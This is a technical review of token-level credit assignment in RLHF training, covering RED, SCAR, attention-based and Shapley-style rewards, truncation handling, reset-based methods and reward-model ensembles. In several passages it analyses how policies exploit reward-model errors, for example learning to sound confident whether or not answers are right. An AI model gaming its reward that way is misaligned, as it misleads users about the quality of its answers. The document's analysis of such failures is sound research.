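A likely reason is the λ of 0.95. Until the value model has learned to predict the final score, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the difference between that score and the model's prediction. RED rewards the token immediately. A larger λ or a better-trained value model might give plain PPO some of the same benefit, but Li and colleagues did not compare RED with either.

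RED's policy also moved further from the reference model, and its KL divergence rose sharply early in training. A weaker KL penalty might have let plain PPO move just as far. Plain PPO's reward levelled off during the run, so more steps alone may not have been enough.

The 2-point lead on Nectar is uncertain, as one of the paper's own variants shows. Li and colleagues spread the reward model's score for the prompt evenly over the response's tokens, so that the rewards added up to the full final score. This variant got almost the same reward as standard RED on training prompts (3.339 against 3.345) but less on test prompts (2.772 against 3.475). A similar shift in test reward could account for part of RED's lead over plain PPO, which is only 1.2 points on the training prompts. With RLOO, RED lowered the reward on Nectar's training prompts from 1.264 to 0.298 but raised it on test prompts from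 −0.079 to 0.253.

### What the noise test covers

Li and colleagues argue that even inaccurate token rewards can lead to good results, and tested this on Nectar. For each response, they added an independent random error to every token's reward except the last, then subtracted the sum of the errors from the last token's reward to keep the total fixed. At an intensity of 1.0, the errors were typically as large as the variation in the rewards. PPO still did better with these rewards than with the sparse reward.

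This is a demanding test of random error. In a response of 200 tokens, the correction at the last token is typically 14 times as large as the error at any other token. But independent errors average out, so over 100 responses with the same opening, their average is a tenth as large as a single error.

A reward model can make the same error on many responses. Suppose it overrates any response with a confident opening by 1 point for the first 40 tokens, until the content becomes clear. With λ at 0.95 and a value model that has not learned this error, the error adds 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.87 points, to the opening word's advantage. The average over 100 such responses is still 0.87, so the policy learns to sound confident whether or not its answers are right.

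Another result in the same paper is more relevant to such errors. Li and colleagues compared RED with a method that divides the final score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. That method also keeps the total fixed, but any errors in how it assigns credit come from the network and are likely to repeat. With LLaMA on Nectar, its final reward was −0.428, well below plain PPO's 1.455. Li and colleagues suggest that the attention weights misled the policy because they do not capture which tokens mattered to the score. One could test RED's tolerance for repeated errors by adding the same error every time the policy writes a particular phrase.

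### Scores without an end-of-sequence marker

The cancellation that protects RED from bad prefix scores doesn't apply to the last score, because there is no later token at which to subtract it. When a length limit cuts a response off, that last score is a prefix score, and its error stays in the total. The sparse reward has the same problem. In the summary above, the policy would have received −7.04 if the limit had fallen just after "for" and −1.83 if it had fallen just after "alone", while the finished summary scored 0.65.

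*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* avoids this problem by giving a fixed score of −1 to any response without an end-of-sequence marker. The policy always samples 53 tokens, and the code replaces everything after the first marker with padding. The fixed score also encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

However, −1 is a penalty only if finished responses score higher. The reward model's scores are shifted so that human-written summaries average 0, but weak summaries can score far lower. In one example, a summary from the model before reinforcement learning scores −3.4, so the policy would have earned 2.4 points more by writing until the limit than by producing that summary.

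Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, recommends subtracting a fixed amount from an unfinished response's score instead. The result still depends on where the text broke off. With a penalty of 1, the summary would get −8.04 if cut after "for" and −2.83 if cut after "alone". If a reward model scored unfinished text 2 points too high, a penalty of 1 would not be enough to make finishing worthwhile.

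The marker can also go missing after the policy has written it. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes an example in software for testing reward models. A user had reported that one model's accuracy changed from 42.9% to 48.0% when the software processed three responses at a time instead of one. While investigating, the developers found that another model's tokenizer was shortening long texts by removing their last tokens, including the marker, even when the setting that adds a marker was on. In a batch of five texts, the two longest had no marker at the end.

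The software still returned a score for these texts, without warning that it came from the wrong token. The developers switched off truncation and moved the padding to the start of each text, and accuracy then varied less with batch size. Because they made both changes together, and Interconnects says the truncation may have been unrelated to the original complaint, the case doesn't show how much the missing markers reduced accuracy.

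In a training run, this fault would affect only the longest responses, so it could be mistaken for a preference about length. A penalty for missing markers would not catch it if the code checks the policy's output, where the marker is still present. The check has to use the exact tokens the reward model receives.

### Leaving cut-off responses out of the loss

A fixed penalty can also punish sound reasoning that was cut off by the length limit, a common problem in training for long reasoning. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that about 40% of responses reached an 8K-token limit at the start of a run. These responses scored 0, even if they would have reached the right answer with more tokens.

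Several recent training runs leave cut-off responses out of the policy's loss, so the policy is neither rewarded nor penalised for them. In *DAPO*, this raised accuracy on AIME problems from 30% to 36%. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* describes a setting that does the same, though it is off by default.

The benefit of excluding truncated responses depends on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that excluding them helped at 8K tokens, helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, penalising them worked better and made answers more concise. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a substantial benefit at 8K but little at 20K, where most of the excluded responses were unproductive. A tight limit cuts off many sound attempts, but a response still unfinished after 20,000 tokens has more often gone wrong, so it is more likely to deserve a penalty.

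*DAPO* later added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 point at the limit of 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Unlike a single penalty at the limit, this also penalizes responses that finish close to the limit, which trains the policy to shorten them. Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% with this change.

PPO adds a complication because its value model also trains on the responses. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens and compared three ways of handling cut-off responses. When all of them were kept, the reward collapsed repeatedly. When they were left out of both the policy's and the value model's training, the reward of finished responses rose, but the share of cut-off responses approached 100%. Leaving them out of the policy's loss while still training the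 value model on them worked best, although the share of cut-off responses still spiked near step 160.

An example shows why the second approach fails. Suppose a policy uses a short method half the time and a long method the other half. The short method always finishes and gets a reward of 0.6. The long method gets 1 when it finishes, but nine times in ten it reaches the limit and gets 0. The short method is much better, averaging 0.6 against 0.1.

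A value model that trains only on finished responses predicts their average reward, about 0.64. The short method scores below this, so the policy learns to avoid it. The few finished responses from the long method score above it, so the policy uses that method more often and more responses reach the limit. A value model that trains on all responses predicts 0.35. Finished responses from both methods then score above the prediction, but the short method finishes ten times as often, so it is reinforced about four times as much in total.

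Zhou and colleagues prove the general result for a simplified case that treats the whole response as one action. If the value model is accurate for finished responses and is never trained on cut-off ones, training maximises the policy's average reward on finished responses and gives it no direct incentive to finish. The same reasoning applies to GRPO if its baseline, the group average, excludes cut-off responses. Accuracy on finished responses can therefore rise while the policy finishes less often, which makes it a poor measure of progress in such runs.

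A run can also leave cut-off responses out of the loss and still penalize them indirectly. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on puzzle games, with many answers per game and up to 8,192 tokens per answer. Training excluded cut-off answers from the loss but subtracted 0.005 points from the game's reward for every answer, finished or not. When the trained model later received the rules of unfamiliar games, its share of answers without a plan rose from 2% to 57% because it used up its tokens reasoning about the rules. The untrained model's share stayed at 1%. The lack of a direct penalty for cut-off answers may have contributed to the increase. The trained model still solved far more games than the untrained one.

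All these runs used rules or programs to score responses, so a cut-off response had a clear score, such as 0 for a missing answer. A preference-trained reward model gives it an arbitrary score instead. That strengthens the case for leaving cut-off responses out of the policy's loss, but training the value model still requires a score for them. This could be a constant, such as the −1 in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, as long as it is lower than the average score of finished responses. Otherwise the value model's estimates would not steer the policy toward finishing its responses.

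## Training runs that score responses with parts removed

RED rewards each sentence based only on the text so far, so the cold water step in the egg answer earns the same reward whether the rest of the answer builds on it or contradicts it. Scoring the response again with parts removed lets a method take later text into account. But this requires many more calls to the reward model, and the texts being scored look less like the preference data.

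### How SCAR turns subset scores into credits

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues that fills gaps with blank spaces, treats single tokens as parts in very short responses, phrases found by a grammatical parser in medium ones, and whole sentences in long ones. It combines the subset scores with the Shapley formula:

credit of part i = sum over all subsets S without i of w(S) · [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ]

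w(S) = |S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N!

Here v is the reward model's score, N is the total number of parts and |S| is the number of parts in S. The weight w(S) is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. With three parts, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty or has two parts, and 1/6 when S has one part.

Suppose the reward model gives the subsets of the egg answer these scores:

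| Parts kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Sentence A adds 1 point on its own, 2 when added to B, 1 when added to C, and 3 when added to B and C together. Its credit is the weighted average of these, 1/3 · 1 + 1/6 · 2 + 1/6 · 1 + 1/3 · 3, or 1.83. The same calculation gives 0.83 for B and 0.33 for C.

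Now suppose the reward model makes one mistake. It scores "Then put it in cold water. That stops the yolk from cooking any further." at 2 instead of 0, perhaps because the two sentences fit together well, even though the instruction to boil the egg is missing.

| Score of B and C | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 3 |

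The mistake reduces A's credit by more than a third and doubles C's. The credits still add up to the response's score of 3, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

In general, an error e in the score of a subset with s of the N parts moves

e / (number of subsets with s parts)

from the missing parts to the ones that remain. In the egg answer, that is 2/3 of a point. Longer responses dilute isolated errors. With ten sentences, 252 subsets have five sentences each, so an error of 2 in one of them moves less than 0.01 points. Errors that many subsets share don't shrink in this way. If the reward model overrates every subset that lacks the opening sentence by 2 points, except the empty one, the opening loses 1.8 points of credit.

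SCAR uses Owen values to reduce the number of subsets it scores. Owen values are a variant of Shapley values for parts that belong to groups, such as the phrases of one sentence, and they average only over orders that keep each group together. Four sentences in two pairs need 12 of the 16 subsets, and the reduction grows quickly when groups contain smaller groups. Koo and colleagues also use Owen values and state that they equal Shapley values, but the egg answer is a counterexample. If A and B form a group, the credits become 1.75, 0.75 and 0.5, so C's credit rises by 50% although the scores stay the same.

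The choice of parts matters more for compute time than for reward. When Cao and colleagues trained a model on summaries, 1,000 steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as parts and 7 with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, but they ran each version only once.

### What SCAR gained in training

Cao and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three tasks, with five random seeds for each. The uniform baseline in the table splits the final score evenly among all tokens.

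| Task | Policy | Sparse reward | Uniform reward | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (IMDB) | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful dialogue (HH-RLHF) | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These are average rewards on test prompts. On summaries, the uniform baseline, which spreads the reward evenly across tokens, raised the average by 0.08 points, while SCAR raised it by 2.75. Having a reward at every token therefore cannot explain SCAR's gain, so where SCAR placed the credit must have mattered. A stricter control, which Cao and colleagues did not run, would shuffle SCAR's credits among the phrases of each summary, keeping their sizes and signs but removing any information about which phrase earned them.

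Language model judges also preferred SCAR's policies to those from sparse-reward training, but by less than the rewards suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred its dialogue responses 56.3% of the time, each over about 1,000 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula can roughly convert a lead in reward into an expected preference rate. The average lead on dialogue, 0.38 points, corresponds to 59%, close to the judge's 56.3%. A lead of 2.75 points on summaries corresponds to 94%, far above the judge's 61.2%.

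The summary policy therefore probably earned much of its extra reward from errors in the reward model, which had matched human preferences on only about 74% of held-out pairs. SCAR isn't necessarily the cause, since any method that raises the reward faster also reaches such errors sooner. On film reviews, SCAR achieved more reward than sparse training at the same distance from the reference model, but Cao and colleagues show this comparison only for that task.

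SCAR assumes that the reward model can score partial text meaningfully, which is most plausible for the film reviews. A sentiment classifier serves as the reward model there, and a word like "moving" sounds positive with or without its neighbours. In one example, the policy completed "While some scenes were" by calling the scenes disturbing to sit through but the story "deeply powerful and moving". SCAR gave "moving" 4.0 points and "powerful" 2.2, and it penalised words in the complaint about the scenes. It also gave the full stop 0.8 points, although punctuation expresses no sentiment.

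Advice and summaries depend more on context. Cao and colleagues did not measure how well their two preference-trained reward models scored text with blanks. The higher rewards after training are only indirect evidence that the models scored such text well, since RED also raised the reward while penalising the word "for" in a good summary.

### Credits turned into shares

Koo and colleagues estimate credits for single tokens by fitting their linear model to the scores of many masked versions. A token's credit is the fixed amount the linear model adds to the score when the token is present. The method has two variants, named after the explanation tools they use, SHAP and LIME. SHAP weights the masked versions so that the credits approximate Shapley values, while LIME usually gives more weight to versions that resemble the original.

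A softmax function then produces the positive shares used as rewards:

share of token i = exp(credit of i) / sum of exp(credit) over all tokens

Dividing the final score among the parts of a response with a softmax removes negative credit. If three parts have credits of 3, 1 and −1 and the final score is 3, their shares are 2.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The harmful part gets a small reward instead of a one-point penalty.

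The softmax also evens out small differences. A token whose credit is 0.1 higher than another's receives only 11% more reward. In a response of 200 tokens with a score of 6, the average credit is about 0.03, so many tokens will receive nearly equal rewards. The method is then almost equivalent to the uniform baseline, which Koo and colleagues did not test.

They mix these rewards with the sparse reward, and in some runs with a reward based on the reward model's attention weights. They choose the proportions with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. Each trial trains a policy on 80 prompts with one set of proportions and measures its average reward on held-out prompts. The first five trials are spread across the possible mixes. After that, they use a statistical model of the results so far to choose each new mix. After 25 trials, they use the best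 mix for a full training run.

The table gives results for OpenLLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF. The win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Token rewards from | Mix chosen by search? | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sparse reward) | no | 5.94 | 48.7% |
| Attention | no | 6.24 | 51.4% |
| SHAP | no | 5.91 | 54.0% |
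| LIME | no | 5.86 | 54.4% |
| SHAP | yes | 5.99 | 55.8% |
| LIME | yes | 6.26 | 57.6% |
| SHAP and attention | yes | 6.47 | 56.9% |
| LIME and attention | yes | 6.30 | 54.1% |
| SHAP and LIME | yes | 6.58 | 56.3% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention | yes | 5.74 | 51.0% |

On their own, SHAP and LIME did not raise the reward, but they raised the win rate by more than 5 points, which Koo and colleagues take as a sign that the policies overfitted the reward model less. However, the sparse-reward policy did badly mainly on instructions unlike its training data. It beat the starting model 56% of the time on AlpacaEval's helpfulness prompts.

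The 6.58 for SHAP and LIME together probably overstates the true gain because it is the best of six searched mixes. The mix of SHAP, LIME and attention ended up below the sparse reward, even though the search could have reproduced the best mix exactly by setting the weight of attention to zero. Koo and colleagues attribute this to too few trials for the larger search space.

The search also makes later mixes look better than they are. To save time, each trial continues from the best policy so far, so later trials start from a better-trained policy. On UltraFeedback, a second preference dataset, the searched mixes scored between 4.37 and 4.51, compared with 4.35 for the sparse reward. The starting model already scored 4.34, so PPO barely improved the reward with any method.

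Cao and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF with the same starting policy and the same reward model. Their Shapley credits, which kept their signs, raised the reward by 0.38 points over the sparse reward, while SHAP alone lowered it by 0.03. The softmax is an obvious possible reason the studies' results differ, but the studies also used different part sizes and training settings.

### Attention-based credit, which needs no altered text

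Both studies compare their methods with the one in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which never alters the response. This method averages the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, rescales them so that the weights on the response's tokens add up to 1, and gives each token a reward equal to its weight times the final score. The reward model has already computed these weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

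Chan and colleagues tested it on the three tasks that Cao and colleagues later used. The figures are average rewards during training.

| Task | Sparse reward | Uniform reward | Attention-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, training with the attention-based reward reached sparse training's best average reward in fewer than half as many steps. On dialogue, a judge preferred its responses to those from sparse training 69% of the time. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. Cao and colleagues had trouble reproducing the summary results and switched to other code for that task.

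Li and colleagues found the opposite on Nectar, where attention-based credit did worse than plain PPO with both LLaMA and LLaMA3. With LLaMA3, attention-based credit finished at 2.482, slightly below the untrained policy's 2.513, while plain PPO reached 3.965. Training with attention-based credit made the LLaMA3 policy clearly worse, as GPT-4 preferred the untrained policy's answers by 52.5% to 28.0%.

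The results on TL;DR were closer. With LLaMA, attention-based credit earned slightly less reward than plain PPO (0.151 against 0.218), but it beat the starting model more often (60.5% of the time against 56.5%). Plain PPO did better against RED, losing 51.5% to 43.5%, while the attention-trained policy lost 57% to 41%.

Li and colleagues' explanation, that attention weights do not capture which tokens matter, is probably right but doesn't account for the gains elsewhere. The experiments also differed in how well the sparse reward did. In the film review task, Chan and colleagues found that sparse training often collapsed when responses were long, while all the dense rewards, including the uniform one, stayed stable. On dialogue, the uniform reward achieved about 86% of the attention-based reward's gain without any information about which tokens mattered, so much of the benefit there seems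 to come from giving rewards earlier. Plain PPO trained without trouble on Nectar, so there was less for a dense reward to improve and its errors mattered more.

Attention-based credit can reverse the policy's preferences, as Shapley values can, because each token's share depends on the whole response. Suppose the policy has written sentence A and can now add either B, for a final score of 3, or D, for a final score of 2. If the reward model would put 20% of its attention on B but 40% on D, B receives 0.6 and D receives 0.8, so training favours the worse answer.

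Attention patterns also differ between reward models. In an example from Cao and colleagues, much of the credit went to the final full stop, which makes the reward nearly sparse again. A model that attends mostly to the opening would give later sentences almost no reward. Chan and colleagues and Koo and colleagues both reported gains on HH-RLHF, but they used the same reward model for that task, so their results are not independent evidence that the attention of reward models is generally useful. Training one policy with several reward models would show how much the gains depend on the choice of reward model.

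Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that all the tokens in a response get rewards of the same sign, because attention weights are never negative. In a response with a positive score, a false statement with high attention weights therefore gets a large reward. Subset queries can in principle penalise that statement, which is the main reason to accept the extra computation they require.

The uniform baseline shows how much such results depend on the training setup. Chan and colleagues found that it beat the sparse reward on dialogue and lost to it on film reviews. Cao and colleagues, who built on the same code for these tasks, found that it lost on dialogue and won on film reviews. One study reports rewards during training and the other reports them afterwards, but the ranking of a method that adds no information should not change so easily. Differences of half a point between methods on these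 tasks are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### A policy that scores its own reasoning

In mathematics, a method can measure the effect of a missing part without a reward model. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace part of a solution with padding tokens and ask how likely the policy still finds the final answer. For a span s of the reasoning, they compute

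drop(s) = log P(answer, given the full reasoning) − log P(answer, given the reasoning with s padded out)

A large drop means the policy relied on the span. The method tests up to ten spans per solution, such as calculations and sentences, and rescales their drops to weights between 0.5 and 4. Text outside the spans gets a weight of 1, and the answer gets 1.5. These weights multiply the advantages in DAPO, which otherwise treats all tokens in a solution alike. The reward still comes from checking the answer, so misjudging a span changes how strongly training acts on it but doesn't cause a wrong solution to be scored as correct.

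Khandoga and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with three seeds each. As controls, they ran the method with random weights and with inverted weights, which give the most weight to the spans with the smallest drops.

| Weights | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the drops | 84.3% | 86.7% | 78.9% |
| Equal (plain DAPO) | 83.4% | 85.6% | 78.2% |
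| Random | 82.5% | 85.8% | 78.1% |
| Inverted | 81.9% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The gains over plain DAPO are 0.8 to 1.1 points, or about 10 to 14 of the 1,319 test problems. Only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant at the end of training. The method reached plain DAPO's final accuracy after 100 to 225 of the 500 steps, but each 500-step run took 32% to 74% longer.

The controls are the best feature of this experiment, and SCAR's evaluation has no comparable ones. Random weights did not help even though they average 2.25, which suggests that larger updates alone do not explain the gains. Inverted weights came last with all three models, which indicates that the drops contain useful information.

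But the controls do not show that this information is about the content of the spans. Longer spans tended to have larger drops (a correlation of 0.56), so the method tends to give more weight to longer spans and the inverted version to shorter ones. If long spans tend to contain the calculations, weighting spans by length alone might produce the same ranking of methods. A control that weighted spans by length, or one that shuffled the weights among spans of similar length, could help distinguish the effect of length from that of content.

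### Log-probability drops beyond 500

The drops in the answer's log-probability are large enough to raise doubt. Khandoga and colleagues analyzed 13,737 spans and found that 10.9% of the drops exceeded 500 and nearly 87% exceeded 50. A drop of 500 in the natural logarithm means that the answer became about 10²¹⁷ times less likely.

Losing information can't have such a large effect on a short answer. A model with no information about the answer could still spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, this gives each token of the answer a log-probability of −11.9. An answer would need at least 42 tokens for its total to fall below −500, and GSM8K answers are numbers. If the drops measure the probability of the number alone, the padded text must make the policy confidently predict something else, which would be a reaction to a strange input rather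 than to missing information.

Some of the drops in log-probability are actually increases, and their size is implausible. One response has a heading that introduces a calculation of the miles a cyclist plans to ride. Replacing that heading with padding raised the log-probability of the answer by 633. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so it must have been −633 or lower with the full reasoning in place. An answer of a few tokens should not be that unlikely, especially when the policy had just written it. The measured "answer" may include much more text than the number, or the published figures may use a different scale.

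One worked example lets a reader compare the drops in score with what each span contributes. The solution calculates how many of the 36 dishes at a buffet Oliver can eat if he avoids mango.

| Span replaced with padding | Drop |
|---|---|
| A heading about breaking the problem down | 387 |
| Total number of dishes: 36 | 172 |
| Fresh mango: 1/6 × 36 = 6 | 806 |
| Total with mango: 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 646 |
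| Final calculation: 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 |
| Oliver can eat 28 dishes | 190 |

The two largest drops come from removing calculations that the answer depends on. This fits the wider analysis, in which chains of equations were 11 times as common among spans with drops above 500 as among those with drops below 50. But removing the heading causes the third-largest drop, 387, even though the heading contains no information about the problem. The total number of dishes is already in the question, so removing it should cause only a small drop. The final calculation has the smallest drop, probably because the next sentence repeats its result.

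The drops therefore seem to reflect both the lost information and the padding. The method may still work because it only compares spans within one solution. If the padding lowered the answer's log-probability by the same amount for every span, the rescaling would cancel it. But removing a longer span leaves more padding, so the effect probably varies. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that padding in the middle of a text is unfamiliar to the models, and suggest replacing spans with text sampled from the policy, which would take more compute.

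They also interpret the 3.5% of spans whose removal made the answer more likely as distractors that harm the reasoning, citing as evidence that 76% of these spans come from incorrect solutions. But incorrect solutions supplied 83% of all the spans analyzed, so the distractors were slightly less common there than chance would predict.

The method did not help with programming. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, its best result was 53.7%, compared with 54.2% for plain DAPO. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that a program depends on many elements at once, whereas a maths solution leads to a single number. Their rules for finding spans also match arithmetic but miss loops and conditions.

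### Removing whole candidates

Some responses have parts that make sense on their own. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) deals with prompts that ask for several suggestions, such as places to visit. The user needs only one good suggestion, so the reward for the response is the score of its best one. Standard GRPO gives this reward to every token, so poor suggestions get credit for a good one in the same list.

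ShapE-GRPO treats each suggestion as a part and computes its Shapley value. This takes no subset queries, because the score of any subset is simply the highest score among the suggestions in it. The reward model or user only has to rate each complete suggestion once. If the K suggestions have scores R₁ ≥ R₂ ≥ … ≥ R_K, the credit of suggestion j is

(R_j − R_j₊₁) / j + (R_j₊₁ − R_j₊₂) / (j + 1) + … + R_K / K

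Each term divides the gap between two neighbouring scores equally among the suggestions that reach the higher one. Suppose three suggestions score 5, 4 and 3. All three share the first 3 points, the top two share the next point, and the best one keeps the last, so their credits are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. ShapE-GRPO multiplies these credits by K, here 3, to give 7.5, 4.5 and 3 instead of 5 for each.

This avoids two problems that affect SCAR. No filler is used, so the credits cannot reflect a reaction to blanks. The arbitrary level of a reward model's scores also has no effect, because adding 10 to every score adds 10 to both every multiplied credit and the group average that GRPO subtracts. Errors in the scores of complete suggestions remain, and the highest score in a set is especially likely to be an overestimate.

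Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on summaries, code suggestions and film recommendations, and their method outperformed standard GRPO on all three. The padding method of Khandoga and colleagues had failed on code, where a program with a span blanked out usually cannot run. But tests can run and score one of several complete programs without the others.

The approach depends on the parts being independent. The sentences of the egg answer are not, since C refers to B and neither makes sense without A. Treating them as separate suggestions would give C a low score for failing to explain how to boil an egg. Removing one of several documents from a prompt is an intermediate case. The shorter prompt is still ordinary text, but the response may quote the missing document, and the reward model could then score an accurate quotation as if it were made up.

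## Checks that can detect unreliable scores

Credits can add up to the right total and still be assigned to the wrong sentences, so checking the total is not enough to detect bad scores for altered text. The most direct check is to turn the altered text back into complete responses and score those.

### Comparing a score with sampled completions

For a prefix, the check has four steps:

1. Cut responses from the current policy in the same way as the training method does.
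2. Let the policy continue each prefix m times, with the same sampling settings as in training.
3. Score the m complete responses with the reward model and average the scores.
4. Compare this average with the reward model's score for the prefix itself.

Completions that reach the length limit should get the same score they would get in training. Excluding them would make prefixes that tend to lead to rambling look better than they are.

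The average over m completions is an estimate, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the completions' scores divided by √m. In the earlier example, responses that begin with sentence A score 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so their standard deviation is 1.73. With 8 completions, the standard error is 0.61. If the reward model scores A at 1 and the completions average 0, the gap could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take 48 completions.

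Eight completions per prefix are still enough to judge a reward model over many prefixes. Suppose the squared gaps for 100 such prefixes average 1.4. Sampling noise accounts for 1.73² / 8, or about 0.37, leaving 1.03, so the prefix scores are typically wrong by about 1 point. Checking the average gap separately helps distinguish a reward model that scores all unfinished text 2 points too low from one that is right on average but wrong about individual prefixes.

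Checking 100 altered texts with 8 completions each takes 800 completions and 800 calls to the reward model. If each completion adds 250 tokens, the policy writes 200,000 tokens, as many as in 400 responses of 500 tokens. This is practical as an occasional test, but not as a replacement for the altered scores in every update. For example, SCAR scores 12 subsets of a four-sentence response, and replacing the scores of the 11 incomplete subsets with average scores over 8 completions would take 88 completions per response.

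Gaps in the middle are harder to check. Weighting the fillings by Bayes' rule to fit the text after the gap makes the estimate less precise. In the earlier example, a quarter of the fillings mention cold water, and C is 40 times as likely after those as after the others. Of 8 fillings, about 2 will carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate will be about as precise as one from 2.3 ordinary samples. One time in ten, none of the 8 will mention cold water, and the average will be badly wrong without looking unusual.

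The check measures agreement with the reward model's scores for complete text, not with human preference. A reward model that overrates confident answers will overrate the completions too, so its inflated score for a confident opening can pass the check. The average score of the completions also changes as the policy changes, so one check early in training is not enough. Cao and colleagues report no such comparison of SCAR's scores for text with blanks.

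### Giving credit to fresh continuations

If the policy has to write completions anyway, a training method can learn from them directly without scoring altered text. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems with checkable answers. The policy first writes four full solutions to each problem. The method then returns to an earlier step in a failed solution, and the policy writes four new endings from there. The method compares each ending only with the other three and excludes the shared opening from the update.

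For the egg answer, the policy would write four continuations from A. If one scores 3 and the others score −1, the average is 0, and the tokens of the good continuation get an advantage of 3 before rescaling. The cold water step gets credit relative to what the policy would otherwise have written. This method uses no filler, and the reward model scores only complete texts.

Samanta and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to restart. One picks a step at random. In the other, called Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the policy rereads its failed solution and names the first faulty step. According to their theory, if only a share p of the steps leaves much room for improvement, restarting only at those steps needs about 1/p² times fewer samples than restarting at random. With p at 0.1, that is about 100 times fewer, assuming a perfect method of finding such steps.

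They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad maths problems, with three seeds and about eight solutions or endings per problem for every method. SRPO had the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks with Qwen and 6 of 10 with OLMo. These are some of the accuracies for Qwen:

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Random restarts | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
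| StrategyQA | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |

No method improved on the kind of problem it trained on, only on other subjects. Some of those gains varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for SRPO on physics. Better credit for reasoning steps should have helped with olympiad problems too, so part of the gain may have another cause, such as a change in how the model lays out its answers. Random restarts also helped Qwen on CommonsenseQA and physics but hurt OLMo on both.

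The evidence from programming is clearer. On 383 LiveCodeBench problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster. Samanta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to find the first error in the failed programs' reasoning. About half of SRPO's restarts came at or before that error, and in 28.7% of those cases at least one of the four new endings was correct. When the restart came after the error and so kept it, at least one was correct 16.3% of the time.

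In the programming run, SRPO processed only 8% more tokens than GRPO, because the new endings reuse the text before the restart. Training took 51% longer, though, since the new endings cannot start until the first solutions are finished and the policy has located an error. In 65% to 88% of cases, all four endings got the same reward, so comparing them provided no training signal.

A preference-trained reward model would rarely give four endings exactly the same score, so less would be wasted, but the differences between scores could be noise. Samanta and colleagues tested only rewards from checked answers and left other rewards to future work. Their method continues from truncated text but does not test a reward model's score for that text.

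### Disagreement between reward models

A check that needs fewer resources is to score the same text with several reward models that differ only in their training seed. The models should roughly agree if the preference data determine the score. Otherwise, each model's score depends partly on its random start, and the scores should spread out.

However, raw scores can differ between reward models for a harmless reason. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that preference training doesn't determine the constant a model adds to all its scores for a prompt, so different models may add different constants. Suppose three models score the full egg answer 3, 5 and 1, and the answer without C 2, 4 and 0. Their scores for the altered text differ by up to 4 points, yet all three give C a credit of 1. Credit assignment checks should therefore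 compare the models' score differences between two texts rather than their scores for one.

Researchers developed ensembles of reward models to stop policies from exploiting errors in complete responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on labels from a larger one, which stood in for human judgment. They then gave the policy either the lowest of the five scores or

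average score − λ · variance of the scores

If four models score a response 3 and the fifth scores it −2, the average is 2 and the variance is 4. With λ at 0.5, the policy receives a reward of 0.

When Coste and colleagues chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, both rules prevented the decline in true quality that a single reward model caused, even with a quarter of the training labels flipped. In PPO, the rules worked when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited how much the policy improved.

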